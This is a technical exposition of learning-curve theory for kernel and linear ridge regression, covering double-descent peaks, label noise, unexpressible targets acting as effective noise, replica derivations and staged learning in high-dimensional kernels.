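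In *Learning between the peaks*, Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026) derive this behaviour from the data instead of assuming a spectrum. They study polynomial kernels on Gaussian inputs whose variance differs between directions and decays as a power law. If all directions have equal variance, the kernel's eigenvalues form large groups with gaps between them, and the variance of the predictions has peaks. As the decay becomes steeper, the groups spread out and the peaks shrink. Once the decay exponent exceeds 1, the variance of the predictions in the ridgeless case stays at a plateau that does not depend on n. Rizzi and colleagues point out that images also have power-law spectra in a suitable basis, and that the variance of real data is far from equal in all directions.

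With a fixed positive ridge, a smooth spectrum can still produce a broad hump. The factor γ/(1 − γ) is zero when there are no data, and it returns to zero as n goes to infinity because κ approaches λ and the term nλ/κ accounts for nearly all of the n units. In between, the variance caused by label noise must reach a maximum. Whether the test error also peaks depends on how fast the bias falls in the same range. Simon and colleagues also describe error curves that rise from the first examples, with any spectrum, if the target lies in modes with very small eigenvalues. They distinguish these curves from double descent.

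### Tests on digits and photographs

Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Nobody knows the true distribution of such images, so they treated each collection as if it were the entire distribution. They computed the kernel between every pair of images, found the eigenvalues and modes of the resulting matrix, and used all the labels to calculate the target's coefficients. The predicted learning curve therefore depends on the full data set, including images outside the training set. This procedure tests whether the formula is right, but someone who has only the training set could not make the same prediction.

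The main experiment used a Gaussian kernel with a ridge of 0.01. Without label noise, the predicted curves closely matched the measured ones on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The kernel had similar eigenvalues on the two datasets, but the target's power was distributed very differently over the modes. The model learns faster when more of that power is in the leading modes.

They then added noise of variance 0.5 to the labels, which is heavy because the target's total power in their set-up is 1. The test error became non-monotonic on both collections, with a peak. To find the cause, they measured the mean and variance of the predictions over 150 trials. The variance alone produced the peak, and both parts followed the theoretical curves.

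The formula also gives the error on the training labels as (λ/κ)² times the sum of the test error and σ². On MNIST with label noise of variance 0.5, the training error can exceed the test error because only the training error includes that noise.

Another experiment used a kernel that describes a very wide two-layer neural network to tell zeros from ones and, as a separate task, eights from nines. The eigenvalues were again nearly the same for both tasks, but the error fell faster for zeros and ones because the leading modes contained more of that target. The theory predicted both error curves well.

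Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, removed the ridge. They trained on between 2 and 20,000 MNIST images, using two Gaussian kernels of different widths and a kernel that corresponds to a five-layer network. They estimated the eigenvalues and coefficients from 25,000 images and found excellent agreement between the theory's predictions and the average of 50 runs. Simon and colleagues cite similar success on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, for kernels taken from the kind of deep network used in image recognition.

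### From a physicist's calculation to a theorem

Canatar and colleagues obtained the formula with the replica method, which physicists developed for disordered materials. They define a probability distribution over the model's weights that gives higher probability to weights with a smaller training loss. As a parameter corresponding to temperature goes to zero, the distribution concentrates on the weights that training would return. They derive the test error from the logarithm of the distribution's normalising constant Z, averaged over all training sets.

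Averaging a whole-number power of Z is easier than averaging its logarithm, because Zᵐ describes m copies of the model trained on the same data. The method computes the average of Zᵐ for whole numbers m, assumes the resulting formula holds for any m, and lets m go to zero to recover the average of the logarithm. Nothing guarantees that this extension beyond whole numbers is valid. The calculation also assumes that all copies are statistically alike, which Canatar and colleagues justify by noting that the training problem has a single minimum.

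The calculation also approximates the model's error at a random input. This error is a sum of many uncorrelated terms, one for each mode, and the calculation replaces it with a Gaussian variable of the same mean and covariance. For a real kernel this can't be exactly right. On the circle, for instance, cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, so the value of one mode fixes the value of another, although the two are uncorrelated. Canatar and colleagues justify the approximation by its match with experiments. Simon and colleagues avoid replicas and need only linear algebra, using the conservation law to fix κ. They too replace the modes with independent Gaussian features, and they call this part of their work nonrigorous; only the conservation law is exact.

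Several groups reached the formula by different routes, which is some evidence for it. Simon and colleagues trace it to work by Peter Sollich in 2001. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026), which uses the formula as its main theoretical tool, lists a dozen derivations, about half for kernel regression and half for linear ridge regression.

Cheng and Montanari proved the formula for linear regression with explicit error bounds, including the case of infinitely many features. Their proof doesn't require n and the number of features to grow in proportion, as earlier proofs did. It bounds the relative error, so the formula remains informative even when the test error is close to zero. It also applies to nearly every draw of the training inputs, not just to the average. The features must either be independent after rescaling, with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's,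 or satisfy a related concentration condition. The target must also have little power in modes with small eigenvalues.

Misiakiewicz and Saeed point out that the condition on the features excludes most non-linear kernels on a sphere. Their theorem replaces it with weaker requirements on two groups of modes. For the leading modes, the tails of the feature values must not be too heavy. The remaining modes must together add almost the same constant to every diagonal entry of the kernel matrix and almost nothing elsewhere, so that they act like an additional ridge. Misiakiewicz and Saeed verify these requirements for kernels that depend only on the dot product of two inputs, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere. They also drop the restriction on the target, which Cheng and Montanari had suspected was an artefact of their own proof.

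Misiakiewicz and Saeed also proved that generalised cross-validation, a standard method that corrects the training error for the model's flexibility, accurately estimates the test error under the same conditions, even in the ridgeless limit. The method doesn't require knowing the modes or the target.

The guarantees are weakest at the peak. In Cheng and Montanari's theorem for ridgeless regression, the error bound grows as 1 − γ shrinks. The theorem also requires the smallest eigenvalue of the training inputs' covariance matrix to stay away from zero, which Cheng and Montanari establish only when n is not too close to the number of features. Some such restriction is unavoidable because, as Zhu and Lu found, a few rare training sets can dominate the average error near the threshold.

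For real images, support for the formula is still mainly experimental. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) says that the idealised conditions behind it "emphatically do not apply to any realistic instance" of kernel regression. The paper still uses the formula because experiments by several groups have found only small errors in its predictions, even with modest numbers of training examples.

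## Targets the model cannot express act as noise

Test error can also peak without label noise, when the model cannot express the target. Suppose the price of a flat depends only on its size and view, and a model has only the size as an input. Two flats of 70 square metres may then sell for 300,000 and 340,000. Both labels are correct, but no function of size alone can fit them, and someone who saw only the sizes and prices couldn't tell the 40,000 difference from a recording error.

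The effect of the view is a component of the target that the model cannot express, so the test error can't fall below the power of this component, however many examples there are. The component also disturbs the weights the model learns, much as label noise would, so the learning curve can have a peak even if every label is correct.

### Linear regression with omitted inputs

Let the target be a weighted sum of independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the model use only N of them. Hastie and colleagues analyse this case too, but they vary the number of included inputs where a learning curve varies n. Each label is now a sum of three parts:

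y = effect of the included inputs + effect of the omitted inputs + ε.

The squared true weights sum to s for the included inputs and u for the omitted ones. The omitted inputs add a Gaussian term with mean zero and variance u to each label. Like label noise, this term is independent across examples and independent of the included inputs. Training uses only the included inputs and the labels, so the learned weights have the same distribution as they would with no omitted inputs and Gaussian label noise of variance σ² + u, which is called the effective noise.

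The two kinds of noise differ on new inputs. The test error compares the prediction with the target, which doesn't contain ε but does contain the effect of the omitted inputs. Every prediction misses that effect, which adds u to the test error at any n. Without a ridge, and with α = n/N, the earlier formulas become

test error = s(1 − α) + (σ² + u)α/(1 − α) + u for α below 1,

test error = (σ² + u)/(α − 1) + u for α above 1.

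With clean labels, the first formula simplifies to s(1 − α) + u/(1 − α). The error is lowest at α = 1 − √(u/s), where it equals 2√(su). In the earlier regression with 1,000 weights, omitting inputs that carry 1 per cent of the target's power would put the minimum at about n = 900, with an error of 0.20. Label noise with a variance of 0.01 had almost the same effect. If the omitted inputs carry more than half of the power, the error rises from the first example up to the threshold.

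Omitted inputs add less noise if they are correlated with the included ones. Larger flats usually have more rooms, so a model without the number of rooms can use size as a substitute. The term u includes only the part of the omitted effect that no linear function of the included inputs can predict. If the inputs are jointly Gaussian, this part is independent of the included inputs, so the argument above still holds.

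### An experiment with 960 inputs

Canatar and colleagues simulated a target that is a linear function of 960 independent Gaussian inputs, with random weights of variance 1/960, so its total power is about 1. Their kernel used 800 of the inputs and gave the other 160 an eigenvalue of zero. They ran 50 trials with a ridge of 0.01 and no label noise. The learning curve still had a double-descent peak and levelled off above zero. They give the floor as 0.2, which is the ratio of the omitted inputs' power to the included inputs' power (160/800). The omitted inputs' share of the total power is 160/960, or 0.17.

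The ridgeless formulas, with s = 0.83 and u = 0.17, give the values below. For α below 1 the bias is s(1 − α)² + u, and above 1 it is u. The last column is for a model that uses all 960 inputs. (Each entry is rounded separately.)

| Training examples | Bias | Variance | Test error | Test error with all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 442 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
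| 640 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 720 | 0.18 | 1.58 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 960 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1,600 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0 |

Test error is lowest at n = 442. Between 640 and 960 examples, the model does worse than always predicting zero, and its error doesn't return to 0.75 until about n = 1,030. At n = 720, cleaning the labels would not reduce the error, because they are already clean. Adding all 160 missing inputs would cut it from 1.75 to 0.25, and adding only 100 of them would cut it to 0.50.

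The expected height of the peak in the experiment is hard to determine because the scale of the ridge is unclear. The description of the experiment gives the included inputs an eigenvalue of 1, but the formulas for this kind of kernel use 1/N. If the eigenvalue was 1/800, a ridge of 0.01 limits the peak to about 0.96, slightly less than the error with no data. If it was 1, the same ridge has 800 times less effect and the peak should exceed 20.

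### The kernel version

A kernel can't express modes with eigenvalue zero. Let u now be the target's total power in those modes. The effective regularisation κ, the learned fractions Lᵢ and the factor γ depend only on n, the ridge and the eigenvalues, so an unexpressible component leaves them unchanged. In the general formula of Canatar and colleagues, it adds u to the bias and, through the bias, raises the variance. With the sum running over the expressible modes, the test error becomes

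test error = (Σ (1 − Lᵢ)² aᵢ² + γ(σ² + u))/(1 − γ) + u.

In the replica calculation, σ² and u affect training only through their sum. The calculation uses the covariance between the errors that the m copies of the model make at a random input. Because all copies share the same labels, label noise adds σ² to every entry of this covariance matrix and the unexpressible component adds u. Canatar and colleagues therefore set u to zero until the end, then replace σ² with σ² + u and add u to the test error.

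Simon and colleagues state the equivalence in reverse, saying that noise has the same effect as target power in modes with zero learnability. The match is exact in their convention because their test error includes the noise on the test labels, so label noise and unlearnable target power both leave a floor under the test error.

Because the bias now never drops below u, clean labels alone do not keep the variance small when γ is close to 1. The unexpressible component also makes the test error approach its floor more slowly as the training set grows. For equal eigenvalues and a fixed positive ridge, Canatar and colleagues find that, for large α, the gap between the test error and its floor shrinks as 1/α² without effective noise but only as 1/α with it.

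With a ridgeless kernel whose non-zero eigenvalues follow the power law i⁻ᵖ, the test error doesn't reach the floor. The overfitting coefficient stays at p as the training set grows, so with clean labels the test error tends to pu, where u is the power of the unexpressible component. For p = 2, this limit is twice that power.

### Why a fixed function can behave like random noise

An unexpressible component r(x) has the same value every time the same input comes up, so it is not random. This is easy to forget when the example is a sum with Gaussian inputs omitted at random. The circle kernel from earlier, with the target cos 3θ, is a better example because the model has the full input θ and no variable is hidden, but the kernel still can't represent the target.

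The random choice of training inputs makes r look random. By definition, r is uncorrelated with every expressible mode, meaning their product averages zero over all inputs. (If it didn't, part of r would be expressible.) Over n training inputs, the average is usually not exactly zero. On those inputs, cos 3θ may by chance be mostly positive where cos θ is positive, and training then gives cos θ some weight it shouldn't have. For a mode with mean square 1, this average has mean zero and variance roughly u/n. The corresponding average for label noise has variance σ²/n.

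r(x) resembles label noise only when the inputs are drawn at random. For example, cos 3θ equals 1 at the angles 0°, 120° and 240°, so a ridgeless model trained on these three angles always learns the constant function 1, and repeating the experiment would never average out the error. The two also differ in that measuring the label of one input many times averages away the label noise but leaves r(x) unchanged.

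Even when inputs are random, a target can be uncorrelated with them but still depend on them. Suppose a linear model has one standard Gaussian input x and one weight, and the target is x³ − 3x. The target is uncorrelated with x, so the best weight is zero and the model can express none of the target's power, which is 6. But the target is largest at the rare, extreme inputs that most influence the fitted weight. For large n, the variance of the fitted weight is 42/n, while random noise of the same power would give 6/n, so the effective-noise formula underestimates the variance by a factor of seven.

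The discrepancy shrinks when the model has more inputs. Suppose there are d independent Gaussian inputs and the target is still cubic in one of them. Only one weight has the extra scatter, and for large n the total variance is 1 + 6/d times the value for random noise, or 1.6 times for ten inputs and 1.06 times for a hundred. More complicated targets can produce larger discrepancies, but the example shows why the approximation requires either many dimensions or Gaussian features.

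The 960-input experiment can't test this approximation, because for independent Gaussian inputs the omitted part is independent noise. The experiments on digits and photographs can't test it either, because a Gaussian kernel can fit any labels on a finite collection of distinct images. When that collection is treated as the whole distribution, the kernel can express the entire target.

A theorem by Hastie and colleagues about features that a random one-layer network computes from Gaussian inputs is somewhat more relevant. For a particular kind of non-linear network, the limiting test error of minimum-norm regression is the same as with Gaussian features. They illustrate this with simulations of 200 training examples and 100 underlying inputs. The theorem supports using Gaussian features in high dimensions, but it assumes that the target is linear in the features, so it doesn't cover a part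 of the target that the model cannot express.

### Students and teachers that do not match

Gaussian process regression is a probabilistic form of kernel regression. It treats the target as a random function whose values at x and x′ have covariance K(x, x′), and it assumes the labels have noise of a certain variance. The average prediction under these assumptions is the kernel ridge solution, with the assumed noise variance as the ridge. In *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models*, Sollich studies what happens when the assumptions are wrong. A "teacher" process with its own covariance and noise level generates the data, and a "student" process with different settings learns from them.

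If the student's assumptions are right, its predictions are the best possible on average over targets. More data then can't raise the average error, because a predictor that ignored the extra examples would do as well as before. The average error can therefore rise only if the student's assumptions are wrong. For example, ridgeless regression on clean labels assumes zero noise, but when the target has a component the model cannot express, the effective noise is u.

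Sollich derives an approximate learning curve and finds that modes the student could learn but has not yet learned also add to the effective noise. The approximation becomes exact as the number of inputs goes to infinity, but it also closely matched simulations with only ten binary inputs, including curves with as many as three peaks. In these simulations, the teacher's noise variance was 1 and the student's assumed value ranged from 1 down to 0.0001. The modes are products of the binary inputs, which are far from Gaussian, so these simulations are better evidence than the 960-input experiment for treating unlearned parts of a target as noise.

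Sollich also simulated a one-dimensional input distributed uniformly over an interval. One student used the Gaussian kernel, which suits very smooth functions, while the teacher's functions could be differentiated only once. The Gaussian kernel has no zero eigenvalues, so in principle it can learn such a target. But its eigenvalues for rapid oscillations are so small that, according to the theory, the error falls only logarithmically with n. In practice, then, a component can leave something close to an error floor even if it isn't strictly unexpressible. When this student's assumed noise variance was 0.001 and the true value was 0.1, the learning curve also had peaks.

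*Random walk kernels and learning curves for Gaussian process regression* (2012) studies a related case in which the inputs are the nodes of a random graph. It reports a maximum in the learning curve under mismatch and splits the prediction into components near the maximum to look for the cause. Most of the excess error comes from particular regions of the graph, which a single effective noise level for the whole input space can't show.

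### Errors that rise from the first example

A target that the kernel can express can still be so hard to learn that training on a few examples makes the model worse than training on none. For example, take the circle kernel and let the target be √2 cos 2θ, which has power 1 and lies in a mode with eigenvalue 0.05. After one training example at the angle θ₁, the ridgeless model is the label times K(θ, θ₁)/2.1, where 2.1 is the sum of the eigenvalues.

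The mean square of this function, averaged over θ₁, is the sum of the squared eigenvalues divided by 2.1², or 1.505/4.41 = 0.34. Its average overlap with the target is the mode's learnability, only 0.05/2.1 = 0.02. The test error is the target's mean square plus the prediction's mean square minus twice the overlap, or 1.29, up from 1 without any data. For √2 cos θ, with eigenvalue 0.5, the overlap is 0.24 and the error falls to 0.87. For √2 cos 3θ, which the kernel can't express, the overlap is zero and the error rises to 1.34.

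Simon and colleagues derive a general condition by expanding the error formula around n = 0. If the target consists of mode i alone and the labels are clean, the test error rises at first when

ηᵢ < Σ ηⱼ² / (2(Σ ηⱼ + λ)).

For the ridgeless circle kernel, the right-hand side is 1.505/4.2 = 0.36, so the error rises at first for the two double-angle modes and falls for the other three. Without a ridge, the right-hand side is half the average of the eigenvalues, each weighted by its own size. If all eigenvalues are equal, no mode meets the condition, which is why clean linear regression with all its inputs never gets worse. A larger ridge lowers the right-hand side, so fewer modes meet the condition.

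Simon and colleagues wanted to explain plots in two earlier papers where the test error of kernel regression rose from the start. They attribute the rise to overfitting, in which training fits the labels mainly with modes that are easier to learn than the true one. They distinguish it from double descent because a double-descent peak needs a finite number of non-zero eigenvalues, or at least a sharp drop in the spectrum, while the early rise can happen with any spectrum.

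With eigenvalues i⁻², the overfitting coefficient is close to 2. If a clean target lies in a mode with a large index, the test error starts at 1, rises to about 2 and stays there until n is comparable to that index. There is no interpolation threshold near this long plateau.

The distinction is useful for predicting where a curve will rise, but in both cases the rise comes from the variance. Expanding the same formula for a mixed target with noisy labels makes the connection clear. With P for the target's total power, including any unexpressible part, the error rises at first when

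Σ ηᵢaᵢ² / (P + σ²) < Σ ηⱼ² / (2(Σ ηⱼ + λ)).

Label noise and power in unexpressible modes both make the left-hand side smaller. For ridgeless regression with equal eigenvalues, the condition reduces to σ² + u > s. Setting σ = 0 recovers the earlier result for clean labels, where more than half the power must be omitted, and setting u = 0 recovers the one for fully expressible targets, where σ must exceed 1.

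### Whether the bias can rise

Nakkiran remarks that for misspecified problems, such as fitting a linear model to a non-linear target, the bias can increase with the number of examples. Canatar et al. and Simon et al. conclude that bias only decreases, and their formulas also cover targets the model cannot express. These conclusions appear to conflict mostly because the papers use two different definitions of bias.

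Nakkiran's source for the remark is Mei and Montanari (2019), *The generalization error of random features regression*, which studies models whose features are random functions of the input. Like Hastie and colleagues, Mei and Montanari hold the training inputs fixed and average only over the label noise, and they also hold the random features fixed. With clean labels there is nothing to average over, so the variance is zero and the entire test error counts as bias. One of their examples has clean labels and a peak, so the peak is in the bias. Nakkiran's own equations, like those of Canatar and Simon, instead average over whole training sets.

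In the regression with 800 of 960 inputs, the two definitions split the test error into bias and variance differently, although the learned weights and the test error itself are the same under both. As n grows from 442 to 720, the test error rises from 0.75 to 1.75. With averaging over training sets, the bias falls from 0.33 to 0.18 and the variance rises from 0.41 to 1.58. With all 960 inputs of every training example fixed and averaging only over label noise, the bias rises from 0.75 to 1.75 and the variance is zero throughout.

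Nakkiran's remark can still be true under the definition that averages over training sets. One example is a one-weight linear model fitted to the target x³ − 3x. With no data, the weight is zero and the bias is 6, the power of the target. With one training example at x, the fitted weight is (x³ − 3x)/x = x² − 3, which averages −2. The bias rises to 6 + 4 = 10 and the variance rises to 2, even though the labels are clean.

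The average weight moves away from its best value, zero, because the target and the input are uncorrelated but not independent. The formula of Canatar and colleagues leaves out this shift because it replaces the model's error at a random input with a Gaussian variable. So although the bias never rises in the formula, or in settings where the formula is accurate, it can rise for a small model trained on a few examples.

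## Phase transitions and learning stages in kernel models

In ridgeless linear regression, even weak label noise produces a peak in test error at α = 1. With a ridge, the error rises only if the noise exceeds a certain level. *Statistical Mechanics of Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) calculates this level for kernels whose eigenvalues are all equal. Few kernels used in practice have equal eigenvalues, but many of them learn in stages when the inputs are high-dimensional. Each stage follows the equal-eigenvalue model with its own noise level and ridge.

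### Equal eigenvalues and a ridge

Take N modes with eigenvalue 1/N each, a target of power 1 and a ridge λ. The equation for the effective regularisation is then κ = λ + κ/(κ + α), and its positive solution is

κ = (1 + λ − α + R)/2, with R = √((1 + α + λ)² − 4α).

The model has learned the same fraction of every mode, α/(κ + α), so γ = α/(κ + α)². The general formula becomes

test error = (κ² + σ²α)/((κ + α)² − α).

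If the target has an unexpressible component of power u, σ² becomes σ² + u and the whole curve moves up by u, as before. For linear regression on N inputs of variance 1, λ here is the ordinary ridge penalty divided by N.

The part of the error that doesn't depend on the noise, κ²/((κ + α)² − α), never rises with n. The other part is σ² times γ/(1 − γ), and a little algebra gives

γ/(1 − γ) = ½((1 + α + λ)/R − 1).

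This factor depends only on the ratio 4α/(1 + α + λ)², which is zero without data, peaks at α = 1 + λ, and falls back toward zero for very large training sets. At the peak, the factor equals ½(√(1 + 1/λ) − 1), which is 4.5 for λ = 0.01, 1.2 for λ = 0.1 and 0.2 for λ = 1. With a ridge of 1, noise raises the error most when there are twice as many examples as modes, and it then adds only a fifth of its variance.

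The noise-free part is still falling at α = 1 + λ, so the peak of the whole curve comes slightly earlier. Canatar and colleagues computed the peak's position numerically and found that it moves towards 1 + λ as the noise gets stronger.

The table gives the test error for σ² = 0.25.

| α | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
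| 1 | infinite | 1.18 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

A ridge of 0.01 makes the peak finite, but the model at the peak is still worse than one that always predicts zero. With λ = 0.1 the peak has gone. It has also gone with λ = 1, but that model learns more slowly. (The next section deals with the best choice of ridge.)

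### The boundary in the plane of ridge and noise

Adding examples lowers the noise-free part of the error but, while α is below 1 + λ, raises the noise part at the rate σ²(1 + λ − α)/R³. For each α in this range, the two changes cancel at some noise level. The lowest of these levels is the boundary above which the error curve rises somewhere instead of falling everywhere. For λ = 0.1, this level is 0.57 and occurs at α ≈ 0.69, where the curve first flattens as the noise increases.

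For λ of at least 1, the lowest level always belongs to α = 0 and equals 2λ + 1. For smaller λ, Canatar and colleagues obtained

f(λ) = 3λ(3λ + 2 − 2√(1 + λ) √(1 + 9λ) cos θ), with θ = (π + φ)/3,

where φ is the angle between 0 and π whose tangent is 8√λ/(9λ(3λ + 2) − 1). The denominator is negative for λ below about 0.05. A calculator's arctangent then returns a negative angle, and one has to add π to it.

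| λ | Error rises somewhere if σ² exceeds | Error rises from the first example if σ² exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.077 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.88 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |

The last column is 2λ + 1, which also follows from the condition for an initial rise in the previous section. If σ² lies between the values in the two columns, the error falls, rises to a peak and falls again. If σ² exceeds the value in the last column, the error rises from the first example to a peak and then falls. Canatar and colleagues call both shapes double descent, although only the curve with the dip has two descents. The dip never occurs when λ ≥ 1.

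A very small ridge penalty is enough when the noise is weak. In the earlier regression with 1,000 weights and σ² = 0.01, the boundary is at λ ≈ 0.0012. This corresponds to an ordinary ridge penalty of 1.2, which is small compared with the typical squared length of a training input, 1,000.

Canatar and colleagues checked the calculated boundary by simulating a kernel with 81 equal eigenvalues. The kernel's modes are products of cosines of four angles. They ran ten trials for each of many pairs of λ and σ² and counted how often the learning curve had a peak. The counts agreed with the boundary. The kernel is non-linear and its input has only four coordinates, so the formula depends on the number of modes rather than the dimension of the input.

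### What the phase transition is

A phase transition is a point where the free energy of a system, as a function of a parameter such as temperature, is not smooth. The transition is first-order if the slope of the free energy jumps there, as it does for water at its boiling point. In the replica calculation, the free energy is minus the logarithm of the normalising constant Z, averaged over training sets. At zero temperature it reduces to the minimum training loss, and α replaces temperature as the parameter that varies.

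The loss in this calculation is the squared misfit divided by 2λ, plus half the sum of squared weights. As λ goes to zero, the model fits every label below α = 1, including the noise, so the misfit is zero. Above α = 1 it has only N weights for n noisy labels, and the misfit averages σ²(n − N), so each additional example adds an average of σ²/(2λ) to the loss. The slope of the free energy therefore jumps at α = 1 from about zero to σ²/(2λ), the value Canatar and colleagues derive. The test error diverges at the same point.

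With clean labels, the misfit is zero on both sides of α = 1. Canatar and colleagues do not count this as a phase transition, although the test error still has a corner at α = 1, where it reaches zero after falling as 1 − α.

With any positive ridge, R is never zero and everything varies smoothly with α. The "phases" in the diagram are therefore different shapes of learning curve, and no quantity jumps at the boundary between them. As the boundary is crossed, a flat spot on the curve becomes a slight rise.

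### Why modes come in groups

A kernel is rotation-invariant if rotating both inputs together leaves K(x, x′) unchanged. The Gaussian kernel is rotation-invariant because it depends only on the distance between the inputs. All kernels that depend only on the dot product and the lengths of the inputs are also rotation-invariant, including those that describe very wide fully connected neural networks. If the inputs have D coordinates and their distribution looks the same in every direction, such as a uniform distribution over a sphere, then rotating a mode gives another function with the same eigenvalue. The modes therefore form groups that share an eigenvalue.

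On the sphere, the first group consists of the D coordinates. The second contains products such as x₁x₂ and differences of squares such as x₁² − x₂². Group K consists of polynomials of degree K, and its number of modes, N_K, is about D^K/K! when D is large. For D = 100, the first three groups have 100, 5,049 and 171,600 modes.

The eigenvalues across all groups sum to the average of K(x, x), which doesn't grow with D for the kernels considered here. Each group's total eigenvalue g_K therefore stays of order one, while the eigenvalue of a single mode, g_K/N_K, shrinks like 1/D^K. In 100 dimensions, if the first and second groups have equal totals, their single-mode eigenvalues differ by a factor of 50. For large D the gaps are so wide that the model finishes learning one group before it starts learning the next. With D = 100, it learns the linear part of the target when n is near 100 and the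 quadratic part when n is near 5,000.

Canatar and colleagues note that in 1999 the physicists Dietrich, Opper and Sompolinsky had already found the same succession of learning stages in support vector machines, which are kernel classifiers.

### How each stage repeats the simple model

Suppose n is comparable to N_L, the number of modes in group L, and write α for n/N_L. The model has already learned the groups before L. In the equation for κ, each of them contributes about κN_K/n, which vanishes for large D. The model has learned almost nothing of the groups after L, and each of these contributes its whole total g_K. What remains is

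κ = λ + (sum of g_K over K > L) + κg_L/(κ + αg_L).

Divide this by g_L and write κ_L for κ/g_L. The result is exactly the equation of the equal-eigenvalue model, with the ridge replaced by the effective ridge

λ_L = (λ + sum of g_K over K > L)/g_L.

Modes the model has yet to learn act like a ridge, as the matrix of kernel values between training inputs shows. An explicit ridge adds λ to each diagonal entry of this matrix. On the sphere, group K contributes g_K to the kernel value between an input and itself, so it adds g_K to each diagonal entry. Its contribution to the kernel value between two different random inputs is typically only g_K/√N_K in size, so for the second group in 100 dimensions, its off-diagonal entries are about 1.4 per cent of its diagonal ones. As long as n is far below N_K, these small entries hardly matter, and the group in effect adds a constant to the diagonal.

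The noise works out in a similar way. Let p_L be the target's power in group L and u_L its power in all later groups. During stage L the bias contains the whole of u_L, just as it would if the kernel couldn't express those groups at all. The test error in this stage is therefore

p_L × (κ_L² + σ_L²α)/((κ_L + α)² − α) + u_L,

with the effective noise, measured relative to the power now being learned,

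σ_L² = (σ² + u_L)/p_L.

The later groups differ from an unexpressible component only in that the model eventually learns them. The error falls to u_L by the end of stage L, and the next stage starts from that level.

The results for equal eigenvalues carry over to each stage. A stage has at most one peak, near n = (1 + λ_L)N_L, and has one only if σ_L² is above the boundary for the ridge λ_L. A kernel with infinitely many groups can in principle have a peak in every stage. A true phase transition requires an effective ridge of zero, so it can occur only in the last group of a kernel with finitely many groups, and only without an explicit ridge.

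For example, suppose D = 100, the labels are clean, there is no explicit ridge, and each group's total in the kernel is a hundredth of the previous group's. The effective ridge is then 0.01 in every stage. If the target has 80 per cent of its power in the first group, 15 per cent in the second and 5 per cent in the third, the effective noise is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 in the first stage and 0.05/0.15 = 0.33 in the second. Both are well above the boundary of about 0.08.

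The large-D formula gives an error that starts at 1, falls to 0.79 at n = 50 and rises to 1.14 at n = 100. The error then falls to 0.17 at about n = 2,100, rises to 0.28 near n = 5,000 and falls again to 0.05. In the third stage nothing remains to act as noise, so the error falls to nearly zero without a peak, with most of the drop complete by about n = 170,000. Both peaks occur even though the kernel can express the target completely.

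### How the decay of the spectrum sets the effective ridge

If the group totals shrink quickly, the later groups have little eigenvalue weight to act as a ridge, so the peaks are high. In the clearest case, each group's total is s times the next group's. Without an explicit ridge, the effective ridge is then 1/(s − 1) in every stage, and γ/(1 − γ) has a maximum of (√s − 1)/2.

| Ratio s | Effective ridge | Largest γ/(1 − γ) | Effective noise needed for a rise |
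|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.21 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 4.5 | 0.078 |

With clean labels, the last column becomes a condition on how much of the target's unlearned power lies beyond the current group when a stage begins. This share must be 75 per cent for s = 2, 38 per cent for s = 10 and 7 per cent for s = 100.

Group totals that follow a power law, K⁻ˢ, behave differently because neighbouring groups become more alike as K grows. Canatar and colleagues find that the effective ridge of stage L is about L/(s − 1) + λLˢ for large L. It grows with every stage, so they conclude that later stages are less prone to overfitting. For totals of 1/K² and no explicit ridge, the exact values in the first three stages are 0.64, 1.6 and 2.6.

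Whether the later peaks disappear also depends on the target. The label noise variance σ² is the same in every stage, but the effective noise is measured relative to p_L, which for many targets shrinks from stage to stage. The effective noise can therefore increase along with the effective ridge, and a later stage may have a peak where an earlier one had none.

### Experiments with 100 and 20 dimensions

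Canatar and colleagues tested the stages with a Gaussian kernel of width ω,

K(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|²/(2Dω²)),

on independent Gaussian inputs with D = 100 and variance 1. For this kernel the group totals are proportional to 1/(ω²ᴷK!), so a wide kernel has a steep spectrum. With ω² = 1, the effective ridge in the first stage is 0.72, and label noise adds at most 0.27 times its variance to the error. With ω² = 900, the value in one set of their experiments, the effective ridge is only 0.0006 and the factor reaches about 21. Noise with half a per cent of the first group's power is then enough to make the curve rise.

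The targets were weighted sums of kernel functions centred on random points, and the results are averages over 100 trials. Near n = 100, a peak appeared when the noise exceeded the calculated boundary. A second, large peak appeared near n = 5,000 and was hard to avoid, because in these targets the power of a group falls so steeply that the effective noise exceeds the boundary in every stage after the first. Kernels with a larger effective ridge had lower peaks.

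They also ran a ridgeless kernel with a power-law spectrum on a sphere in 20 dimensions, where the first three groups have 20, 209 and 1,520 modes. They chose label noise levels based on the boundaries for the first, second and third stages in turn, and averaged the results over 30 trials. In each stage, the error fell steadily when the effective noise was below that stage's boundary, and rose to a peak and then fell when the noise was above the boundary.

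In both experiments, the general formula, evaluated at the actual n and D, fitted the measurements almost perfectly. The simpler formula for infinite D was accurate near the centre of each stage but not between stages. In 20 dimensions, a stage begins before the previous one has levelled off, so treating the stages as cleanly separate is an idealisation.

All these targets are artificial, chosen so that their power in every group is known. The experiments are good evidence that the formula and the boundary are right for symmetric inputs, but they don't show how often real data meet the conditions for several peaks.

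### From an upper bound to exact curves

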